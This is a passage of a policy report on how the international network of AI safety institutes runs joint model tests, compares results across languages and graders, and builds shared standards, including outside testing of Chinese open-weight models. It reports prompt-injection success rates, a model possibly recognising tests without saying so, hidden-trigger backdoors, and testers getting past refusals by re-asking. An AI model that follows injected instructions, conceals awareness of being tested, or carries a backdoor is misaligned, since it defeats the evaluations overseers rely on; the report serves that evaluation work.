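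These averages hide some large gaps. In Japan's own tests, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A tester using only English would have badly underestimated how easy the first model was to attack.

Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, and the rest to the people grading them. The models may not have caused all of these differences, because the translation sometimes changed the question. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". Local law can also change what a prompt tests. A Canadian annotator pointed out that asking for the text of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tests respect for copyright in Canada,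 where the copyright has expired.

The models sometimes answered in the wrong language, and one replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. The Canadian institute noted that many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question.

The third exercise found no consistent pattern across languages. Model A, the larger of the two models in the language part, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. Model B averaged 23%. Model A did better in English than in French, but Model B did better in French (35%) than in English (24%).

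An agent could have a low pass rate without being dangerous, because it also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. The results come from a single run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

Poor ability can also make a model look safer. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian staff who studied the transcripts concluded that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not better at recognising them. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If they are right, institutes will have to repeat these tests with each generation of models.

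Research outside the Network also supports testing in several languages. *MAPS* (2025), a study of agents in eleven languages, found that the agents performed worse and had more security weaknesses in languages other than English. In 2026 Singapore ran a public challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that protections in regional languages were inadequate.

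### Human and automated graders

The exercises show that letting a judge model mark all the answers is risky, though it would be much cheaper. In the second exercise, the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on 5% or less.

A judge can agree with human graders on most answers and still miss many of the harmful ones that a test is meant to find. Japan compared the judge's marks with those of human graders on 400 answers from each of two models. The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers that the humans found unacceptable from one model, and 19 of 30 from the other. It never rejected an answer that a human had accepted, so its errors affected only 10% and 5% of all answers. A common reason for the misses was that the model gave a warning before the harmful information.

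The human marks were not fully reliable either. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Graders in the second exercise could see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them and inflated the agreement. For the third exercise, Singapore kept these verdicts off the main marking sheet.

Judge models and human graders disagreed more in the third exercise, at 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. The change to the marking sheet may explain some of the increase, but the tasks were also harder to judge. If an agent begins a fraud and then stops to ask the user a question, a human grader may count that as partial help, while a judge model may find no completed crime. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. They disagreed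 with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human graders are most needed in the languages with the fewest resources for testing.

### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues looked at what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia ran its own tests in the last two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

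Kenya's role grew. It marked and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and added its own fraud tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and provided the scoring system. Canada's position was similar, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether either institute wanted to run models. Dividing the work this way is efficient because ten institutes don't all need to set up the same test. But an institute that only translates and marks answers gets little practice in running tests, and may not be able to check a partner's result later.

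Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make joint tests slower and more expensive at first. The change seems modest for Canada, since the models in the second exercise were open-weight and anyone could download them. Kenya might also need computing power and a budget that lasts beyond a single exercise.

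### Tests by two institutes

Two institutes can organise a test more easily than ten. The best-known example is the British and American institutes' testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. Both gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biological, cyber and software abilities as well as safeguards. Later that year, the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1.

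The institutes described their work on Claude as "separate but complementary tests". This let them test more in the time they had, but they could check each other's results less thoroughly than if both had run the same test. They published only the American results for biology, so outsiders could not compare the two institutes' findings in that area.

Singapore and South Korea chose a narrower subject, testing whether AI agents can do ordinary office and customer service work without leaking private data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the results in January 2026 in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Nobody attacked the agents during the test. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that most earlier research had looked at deliberate attacks, but that an agent can also leak data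 while carrying out a harmless request.

The two institutes examined 660 attempts. TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak* reports that the best model met about 85% of the criteria for doing the task correctly and 84% of those for safety, but only 40% of its attempts were both fully correct and fully safe. None of the weakest model's attempts were. An average over many criteria can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it is, which matters when institutes decide how to report a joint result.

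In May 2026, UK AISI added an agreement with Australia to its earlier partnerships with the United States and Canada. Such agreements can make it easier to share staff and methods, but the Singapore–Korea test shows that a joint test can be useful without one of the largest institutes.

### From the exercises to frontier models

The Network's exercises avoided most of the difficulties of frontier testing. The three models it named were open-weight and already public, so no developer had to grant access and no launch date limited the time for testing. Gemma 2 was more than seven months old when the first results of the second exercise came out. The tasks were mostly public too, so the institutes did not have to share secret test questions about weapons or cyber-attacks.

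The exercises were not meant to inform release decisions, and the Network warned readers not to use the second one that way. Of the joint tests described here, only the British and American ones took place before a release and could have influenced it directly.

The first exercise took less than two months from the start of testing to publication, but the later ones took longer to report in full. The Network published a summary of the second exercise in February 2025 without the rates of acceptable answers. The full report followed in June, after Google had replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. Vij and colleagues' paper came out in January 2026. This delay did little harm, because the main lessons, about translation and grading, stay useful longer than a model's score, but a warning about a dangerous new ability would have to reach the other members within days.

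The exercises give some reason to expect that two institutes testing the same frontier model would get different results. Experienced teams got clearly different scores on a school maths test, and a test of a frontier agent involves many more choices about tools, instructions and budgets. But those teams found the cause within weeks of sharing their code and transcripts. Members could do the same with a frontier model if the developer let them share the records.

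The most informative next step would be for two institutes to independently run the same difficult test on the same unreleased model and publish both results. The Network has not yet published such a test. In 2026 it has concentrated on written guidance, including the best-practice document its members completed in Seoul.

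## How shared methods become common standards

A shared method lets two institutes run a test the same way, but neither has to accept the other's result or act on it. Accepting results and acting on them require further agreements, and different people would have to approve each step.

| Level of agreement | What has to be agreed | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What terms such as "evaluation" and "attempt" mean | Technical staff |
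| Shared methods | How to choose, run and record a test | Heads of institutes |
| Comparable results | The same version of a test, the same scoring, and settings close enough that different scores reflect different models | Institutes, plus the developer if the model or the records are confidential |
| Mutual recognition | Which institutes are competent, how others can check them and which results count | Governments, plus regulators where a result has legal effects |
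| Common thresholds for action | Which results are unacceptable and what happens then | Ministers or legislatures, plus developers if the response is voluntary |

Even the vocabulary isn't fully settled. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A minister who hears that a model went through three evaluations could reasonably take that to mean three sets of tasks or three whole exercises.

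Chemical safety offers a working example of mutual recognition. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules of good practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories. This prevents duplicate tests, but each government still judges the risk and decides whether to allow the chemical. In the same way, Japan could accept UK AISI's count of successful attacks by a model and still decide against a public warning. Mutual recognition would be harder for AI because a model, unlike a chemical, can be updated the week after it is tested, and foreign inspectors may not be allowed to see the most sensitive tests.

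Common thresholds exist mainly inside companies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025. The policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Governments have agreed on much less. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach and put defining the harms and acceptable risks first. If Britain has not yet defined these for itself, the ten members of the international network of safety institutes are unlikely to do so together soon.

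Governments could agree on a threshold before they recognise one another's tests. They might all declare that no company should release a model with a certain ability. But they would then have to argue about whether a particular model had it.

The Network has reached shared methods for one type of test. It has worked towards comparable results through joint exercises, and in July 2026 two members went a little further by publishing a single assessment of a Chinese model under both institutes' names, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Joint publication shows that the two could agree on a conclusion, but it would take separate tests to show that each would have reached it alone. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose its metrics for testing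 before release, which makes American results harder to compare with anyone else's.

### The consensus of February 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus from its San Diego meeting. The AI Security Institute set them out along with five open questions. Two points concern test design. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Two more concern the quality of the results. Evaluators should check their work even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and they should report uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.

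Another three points are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The last point is that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

It is hard to imagine a serious evaluator objecting to any of this, which probably helped ten governments to agree on it. The open questions show where the agreement stopped:

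- Should an evaluation start from a risk model?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack time, money or staff?
- Which information should they share, and which should they keep back?
- How flexible should a template for reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

The question about risk models matters most for comparing institutes. If one institute bases its evaluation on a novice trying to make a pathogen and another uses a public set of biology questions, both may do careful work and still produce results that can't be compared. Participants in San Diego pointed out that some evaluations don't try to measure risk, so requiring a risk model would have excluded many ordinary benchmarks.

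### The best-practice document of July 2026

Five months later the members turned part of this into detailed advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The advice is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other people's models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. It assumes the evaluator is using an existing test. The members chose this subject because they expect new evaluators to start with it.

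The document leaves out much of what the institutes themselves do. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessments, and studies of how much a model helps people. The members note that many of the practices would still help with agents, but a team preparing a cyber range like Zero Energy would need other guidance on scaffolds and secure test environments.

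Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing and what they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for a public test that measures it. They should read some of the questions, check how the answers are marked, and make sure the best models don't already score near the maximum. They also need to consider whether a model might have seen the questions in training.

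**Comparability.** The members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator marks them. Marking should always be the same for every model. Instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do, because an instruction that suits one model may confuse another. But an evaluator comparing how well two models handle a particular instruction should keep it the same for both.

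For elicitation, evaluators should divide the test questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, typically 70–80% to improve the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. They must not look at the last set while they are still making changes. The members call failing to keep the sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They also want evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they chose the final one.

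Evaluators should start with small runs to catch errors, then keep complete records of the outputs from the model and the automated judge. The records should include the model version, the test code version, the settings and the company that hosted the model. Companies can serve the same open-weight model in different forms, for instance compressed to save memory or limited to shorter texts, so two institutes could report results under the same model name after testing different versions. The members suggest comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

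To catch cheating in large numbers of transcripts, they recommend automated scanners, which evaluators should check against human judgement.

### What evaluators can still decide for themselves

The document's guidance is not binding. It lists many things evaluators "should" do, but nobody checks whether they do them or certifies those who do. Its strictest advice concerns record-keeping, consistent marking and the separation of data. Evaluators still choose the test, the number of attempts, how much reasoning the model may do, whether its safeguards are on, and how to combine the attempts into one score.

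The last of these choices can change a result substantially. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at each task in a test, and three institutes give it five attempts at each task. One institute averages all the attempts and reports 30%. Another counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, and reports about 83%. A third requires at least three successes and reports about 16%. All three have followed the Network's advice if their scoring suits their purpose and they explain it. A minister who sees only the three percentages could not tell why they differ, even though a careful reader could work it out from the explanations.

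Splitting the test into parts can cause a similar problem. If two institutes each reserve ten of 40 questions for the final result, they may choose different ones. A model that answers about half the questions correctly could easily score 40% at one institute and 60% at the other by chance. The members ask evaluators to document the split and add that its percentages are only a rule of thumb. Institutes that want comparable results would have to agree on both the test and the split, and report how uncertain the scores are.

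NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of the AI model's ability. NIST tested the method on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Two institutes could use a similar method to decide whether the gap between their scores needs explaining.

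### The American draft behind the document

The Network based its document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI had released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. The public had 60 days to comment on the draft.

The two texts overlap heavily. NIST divided its practices into three parts, which cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two parts closely and takes its three design principles (comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs) from NIST. It refers readers to NIST's draft about ten times for more detail. The Network's members added more advice on elicitation, much of it from UK AISI, and pointed to testing guidance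 from Singapore.

The Network's document has no real counterpart to NIST's third part, on reporting, apart from short advice on uncertainty and a few other points. This is strange, since three of the eight points of consensus in February were about reporting. The point about languages and cultures is missing too. The introduction mentions that people use AI across languages, but the practices include no guidance for evaluators on this, even though the members had spent much of their joint testing on it. Perhaps they are saving both subjects for later documents.

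The Network also cites the initial public draft of AI 800-2. If NIST changes its advice in response to comments, the members will have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

### Papers by Singapore, Canada and France

Three members wrote their own papers on questions left open in February, and the AI Security Institute summarised them in July. The papers give the views of individual institutes, so they carry less weight than the joint document, but they address harder problems.

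Singapore's paper is about testing AI systems rather than models alone. A bank's customer service agent, for example, consists of a model, the bank's instructions, filters, and tools that can look up accounts or move money. The model might behave well in a laboratory, but the agent could still send a statement to the wrong customer because of a badly designed tool. Singapore recommends identifying the risks of the particular system, building a realistic test environment, and using tasks that represent what people will ask. Evaluators should judge both the result and how the system reached it, using a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and human markers. However, the most realistic tests are also the hardest to compare, because a result for one bank's agent may be of little use to another bank.

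Canada's paper argues for openness, except about sensitive details such as weapons data and successful ways around safeguards. A partner checking a cyber result will therefore still need the secret tasks, so governments can get comparable results for the most dangerous abilities only if they share such material confidentially.

France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. If no plausible result would change the decision, the evaluator can spend the time on something else. It also recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if the results give a reason to. This is sensible for a small institute, but it has the same weakness as UK AISI's light tier.

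The three papers leave the questions about risk models and report templates unanswered. In the joint document, the members also say it is still an open question which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

### The route to formal standards

Best practice becomes a formal standard only when a recognised standards body adopts it. The main international bodies are the ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards organisations such as the British Standards Institution, not safety institutes. An expert from UK AISI can help write a draft, but the national organisation votes on it. To pass, a draft generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

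NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and then offers to standards bodies. In 2025 it asked for comments on the outline of a zero draft on AI testing, meant to fit alongside existing and future ISO/IEC standards. The outline describes how an organisation should derive its tests from its objectives, but it would not determine which cyber test two institutes should run.

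Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and their work can have more direct legal effects. If the European Commission approves one of their standards as a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal duties. In 2023, the Commission asked the two bodies to produce standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

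For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice, which is faster to produce than a harmonised standard. Independent experts led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from about a thousand participants, and the code came out about ten weeks after the date set in the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties until a harmonised standard exists. The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both inside and outside the test. The Network's document includes similar principles and cites the code in a footnote. A company could therefore ignore the Network's advice without consequence but might have to explain a badly run evaluation to the AI Office, which is also a member of the Network.

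The code also requires developers to set measurable levels of risk and decide which they will accept. European law therefore comes closer to setting thresholds for action than anything the Network has published, although each company writes its own thresholds.

Britain has chosen a voluntary route. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, followed a speech at the United Nations in which the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute wants to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and it says it is not seeking to mandate anything. The plan covers how companies develop models as well as testing, because the institute now sees risks emerging during development. The government took a similar approach in October 2023, when it published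 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* and encouraged companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. UK AISI now has three years of testing experience, but it still depends on companies agreeing to take part.

In the United States, companies may write the standards themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading developers, and that the plan allows the Director of National Intelligence to let industry leaders form a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Companies know the technology best and could move faster than ISO. But they would also write the rules for tests that might delay their own products, and other governments would have to decide whether to treat the body's standards as equal to a public institute's.

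### American influence

American officials have openly linked CAISI's work in the Network to its mandate to pursue US dominance of international AI standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards".

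Little in the July document seems to favour the United States. Keeping logs, separating data and checking an AI judge against people are ordinary good science, and would help a Kenyan or French evaluator as much as an American one. Other members also have interests. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026, and the document recommends Britain's Inspect software alongside Singapore's Moonshot. UK AISI has also released much of the rest of its testing system through its Engineering Playbook, so that other organisations can copy it. Shared software can settle details that a committee never discusses, because most users keep the default settings.

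A more realistic concern is American influence over which subjects the Network takes up. CAISI drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, and six months later the Network's first document covered the same subject. In November 2026 NIST released a draft on uplift studies, which the Network had left out. If the members take up uplift studies next, they will again start from an American text. Someone has to write first, but members that never do will find it hard to get the Network to prioritize their own concerns, such as model performance in Kiswahili or Korean.

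Neutrality would matter much more at the higher levels of agreement. Countries could easily spot and ignore a biased recommendation about logs. Under mutual recognition, however, they would accept American results about Chinese models, or about American models that compete with their own, and choices about test budgets and settings could change how the models rank. These countries would need the right to see the records and repeat the tests. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for linked national and international standards and common measurements, and argues that the United States should lead. Other countries would accept American leadership more easily if they could check the measurements.

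Who takes part in setting standards also affects how neutral they are. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could set them: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, the United States and its partners together with China, and a globally inclusive group. The Network is close to the Seoul group. ISO is more inclusive, and China takes part in its AI committee, but a wider membership means more interests to reconcile.

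### How long agreement takes

The Network's first best-practice document came 20 months after its first meeting. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 19-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, or about 6-fold if it doubled every 8 months. For example, if models could handle ten-minute tasks at the first meeting, their successors could handle tasks of about three hours at the faster rate, or one hour at the slower rate, when the document was ready.

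This comparison is a little unfair to the Network, because its members spent much of the first year on joint tests. They discussed the consensus in San Diego in December 2025, so the document took about seven months from that discussion.

| Process | Duration | Growth if horizons double every 4.7 months | Growth if they double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network document, from the San Diego meeting | 7 months | about 3-fold | about 2-fold |
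| EU code of practice, from the start of drafting | 9 months | about 4-fold | about 2-fold |
| Network document, from the first meeting | 20 months | about 19-fold | about 6-fold |
| Typical ISO standard | 36 months | about 200-fold | about 23-fold |

The last row extrapolates far from a short trend, so its numbers are not a forecast. Still, it shows why few people at the institutes expect formal standards to lead the field. In March 2025 the director of UK AISI said that nobody should expect mature standards for current uses of AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

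### Whether methods age more slowly than tests

A 19-fold increase in task length would make most tests useless, but advice about how to run tests could still be useful. The July 2026 document lists the details evaluators should record, including the software differences that caused the mismatched maths scores in the first joint exercise, so institutes that followed it could find such a problem quickly. UK AISI was already advising evaluators in October 2024 to improve instructions on tasks separate from those in the test. That advice has outlasted several generations of models because it rests on statistics, not on anything particular to AI.

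Advice about test settings goes out of date much faster. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use in a test changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. If a standard had fixed a token budget in 2024, two institutes following it now would get matching results that understate what the newest models can do.

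Methods can also fail when models change in kind. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that existing standards for managing AI risks had well-developed terms and practices, but were designed before general-purpose AI and updated too rarely for frontier models. The Network may face the same problem with agents, which its first document mostly leaves out. Even reading transcripts, one of the safest recommendations today, works only as long as models leave visible signs of what they are doing. The members acknowledge that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

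Developers don't treat their own methods as settled either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its account of how companies test for dangerous abilities, a "snapshot". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which scientists still disagree from those where the right practice is known but companies don't follow it. A formal standard can help now where the right practice is known, but where scientists still disagree, it could keep a guess in place for years.

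One solution is to put the principles in a formal standard and the settings in a separate text that institutes can revise every few months. The EU code does something like this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a term whose meaning can change without the code being redrafted. But three institutes that accept the same principles can still report 16%, 30% and 83% for the same model. To get comparable results, they have to agree on the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring, and they would have to renegotiate at least the budget as models improve.

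## Countries and models outside the network

An agreement among all ten members on budgets and scoring would still leave out China, whose companies train some of the world's strongest models and let anyone download many of them. Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). India, most of Africa and all of Latin America are outside the Network too.

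### China's counterpart to an institute

China had no official institute when the Network first met in November 2024. Three months later, at a summit in Paris, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition whose main job is to represent China in talks abroad, including talks with other institutes. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders say the government supports it, and the three researchers find this credible, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

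CnAISDA does not seem to test models itself, but three of its members do: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests check for answers that the Chinese government thinks would damage the country's image. Others resemble British and American tests, such as those that check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found it hard to judge how good these tests were. They also suspected that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions, since the government's first priority at home was economic growth.

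On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for models from development to use. Developers are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and the agency wants countries to coordinate these disclosures. It also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision. It did not say which dangerous abilities developers must test for.

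Three weeks later the market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) lists 49 on particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 on general subjects, such as data and security. China and several other countries have also proposed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Little of this overlaps with what the institutes test, so it does not yet compete with the Network's work, but it shows that China has plenty of practice at getting standards adopted.

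China has had little technical contact with the Network's members. No Chinese body took part in the three joint exercises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that CnAISDA had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Such a meeting would involve much less technical cooperation than joint testing.

The most promising contact is between the two governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The institutes work on the same subject, but a week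 after his speech neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, so it is unclear whether CAISSI or any Chinese testing body will be involved.

### Testing Chinese models from outside

An institute doesn't need a developer's help to test an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it 22 days later and published the results nine days after that (CAISI, 2026). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly.

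They then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, whose developers had switched off some of the safeguards for the capability tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 48% | 70% | 66% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
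| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The maths test is saturated, so it can't usefully distinguish these models. The other three tests show a clear gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own private test.

To turn many scores into one, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

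chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a model 400 points lower has a tenth of the odds, so it would succeed about one time in 11. By this measure, GLM-5.2 had roughly the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The method assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, which is unlikely to be quite true.

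The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. CAISI did not test such altered versions, and it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse the model.

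CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own service, where the results might differ, especially for safeguards. NIST lists searching for backdoors in "adversary" systems among the centre's tasks, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no results on backdoors. Ordinary tests could easily miss a backdoor, because a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally until someone uses the trigger. Outsiders also cannot learn from the downloaded files how a company uses its models internally or whether it has had incidents, which embedded evaluators try to find out at Anthropic and OpenAI.

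Developers also decide when outsiders can use this method. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3, the next version, only through its own services and said it would release the weights in about two weeks. Until then, a foreign institute could test the model only by sending requests to the Chinese company's servers, which are poorly suited to secret tests.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives little sign that the centre rates Chinese models unfairly low, which other countries might suspect because its mandate includes tracking international competition. CAISI called the model probably the strongest open-weight one at its release, and reported that none of 31 public attacks could hijack it through instructions hidden in emails and documents. UK AISI used its own tasks to test the model and reached much the same view of its cyber ability.

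### How far open models lag behind

In 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. Institute staff tested the models on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, with ten runs on each and up to 100 million tokens per run. They then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

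| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | The Last Ones | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This lag is for the best open model on each test, which is the one that matters for security because an attacker can choose it too. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the range.

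The lag is less certain on the ranges than on the narrow tasks, because the institute has only a few ranges. When a model gets stuck halfway through an attack, staff also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Staff did little elicitation on the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The comparison covers only cyber abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

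The open models are cheaper to run. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although each would probably get less far. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek occasionally refused a task.

The biggest doubt concerns Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that broke the trend in April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched models released before that jump, and UK AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open models will make the same jump. If the lag held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. In CAISI's tests in June, GLM-5.2 still earned less than half as many points as Mythos Preview for writing exploits. The lag would grow if the jump came from methods or computing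 power that Chinese companies take longer to acquire, but they may also catch up as quickly as before.

If the lag stays the same, testing a closed model gives a few months' warning before an open model has similar abilities. GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September 2026, so an open model with similar cyber abilities would arrive between January and April 2027. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, defenders had one to four months left to prepare. They can have less time if someone steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards.

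Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. The EU could order a Chinese developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can prevent an open release.

### India, Kenya and countries without an institute

India has an institute but is not a member of the Network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in the testing session that most of the Network's members attended. The institute's structure can't be the obstacle, because Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing bodies, like the institutes of Canada and France, which are both members. India's absence is also a practical loss, since Singapore's staff adapted the tasks when the Network tested agents in Hindi.

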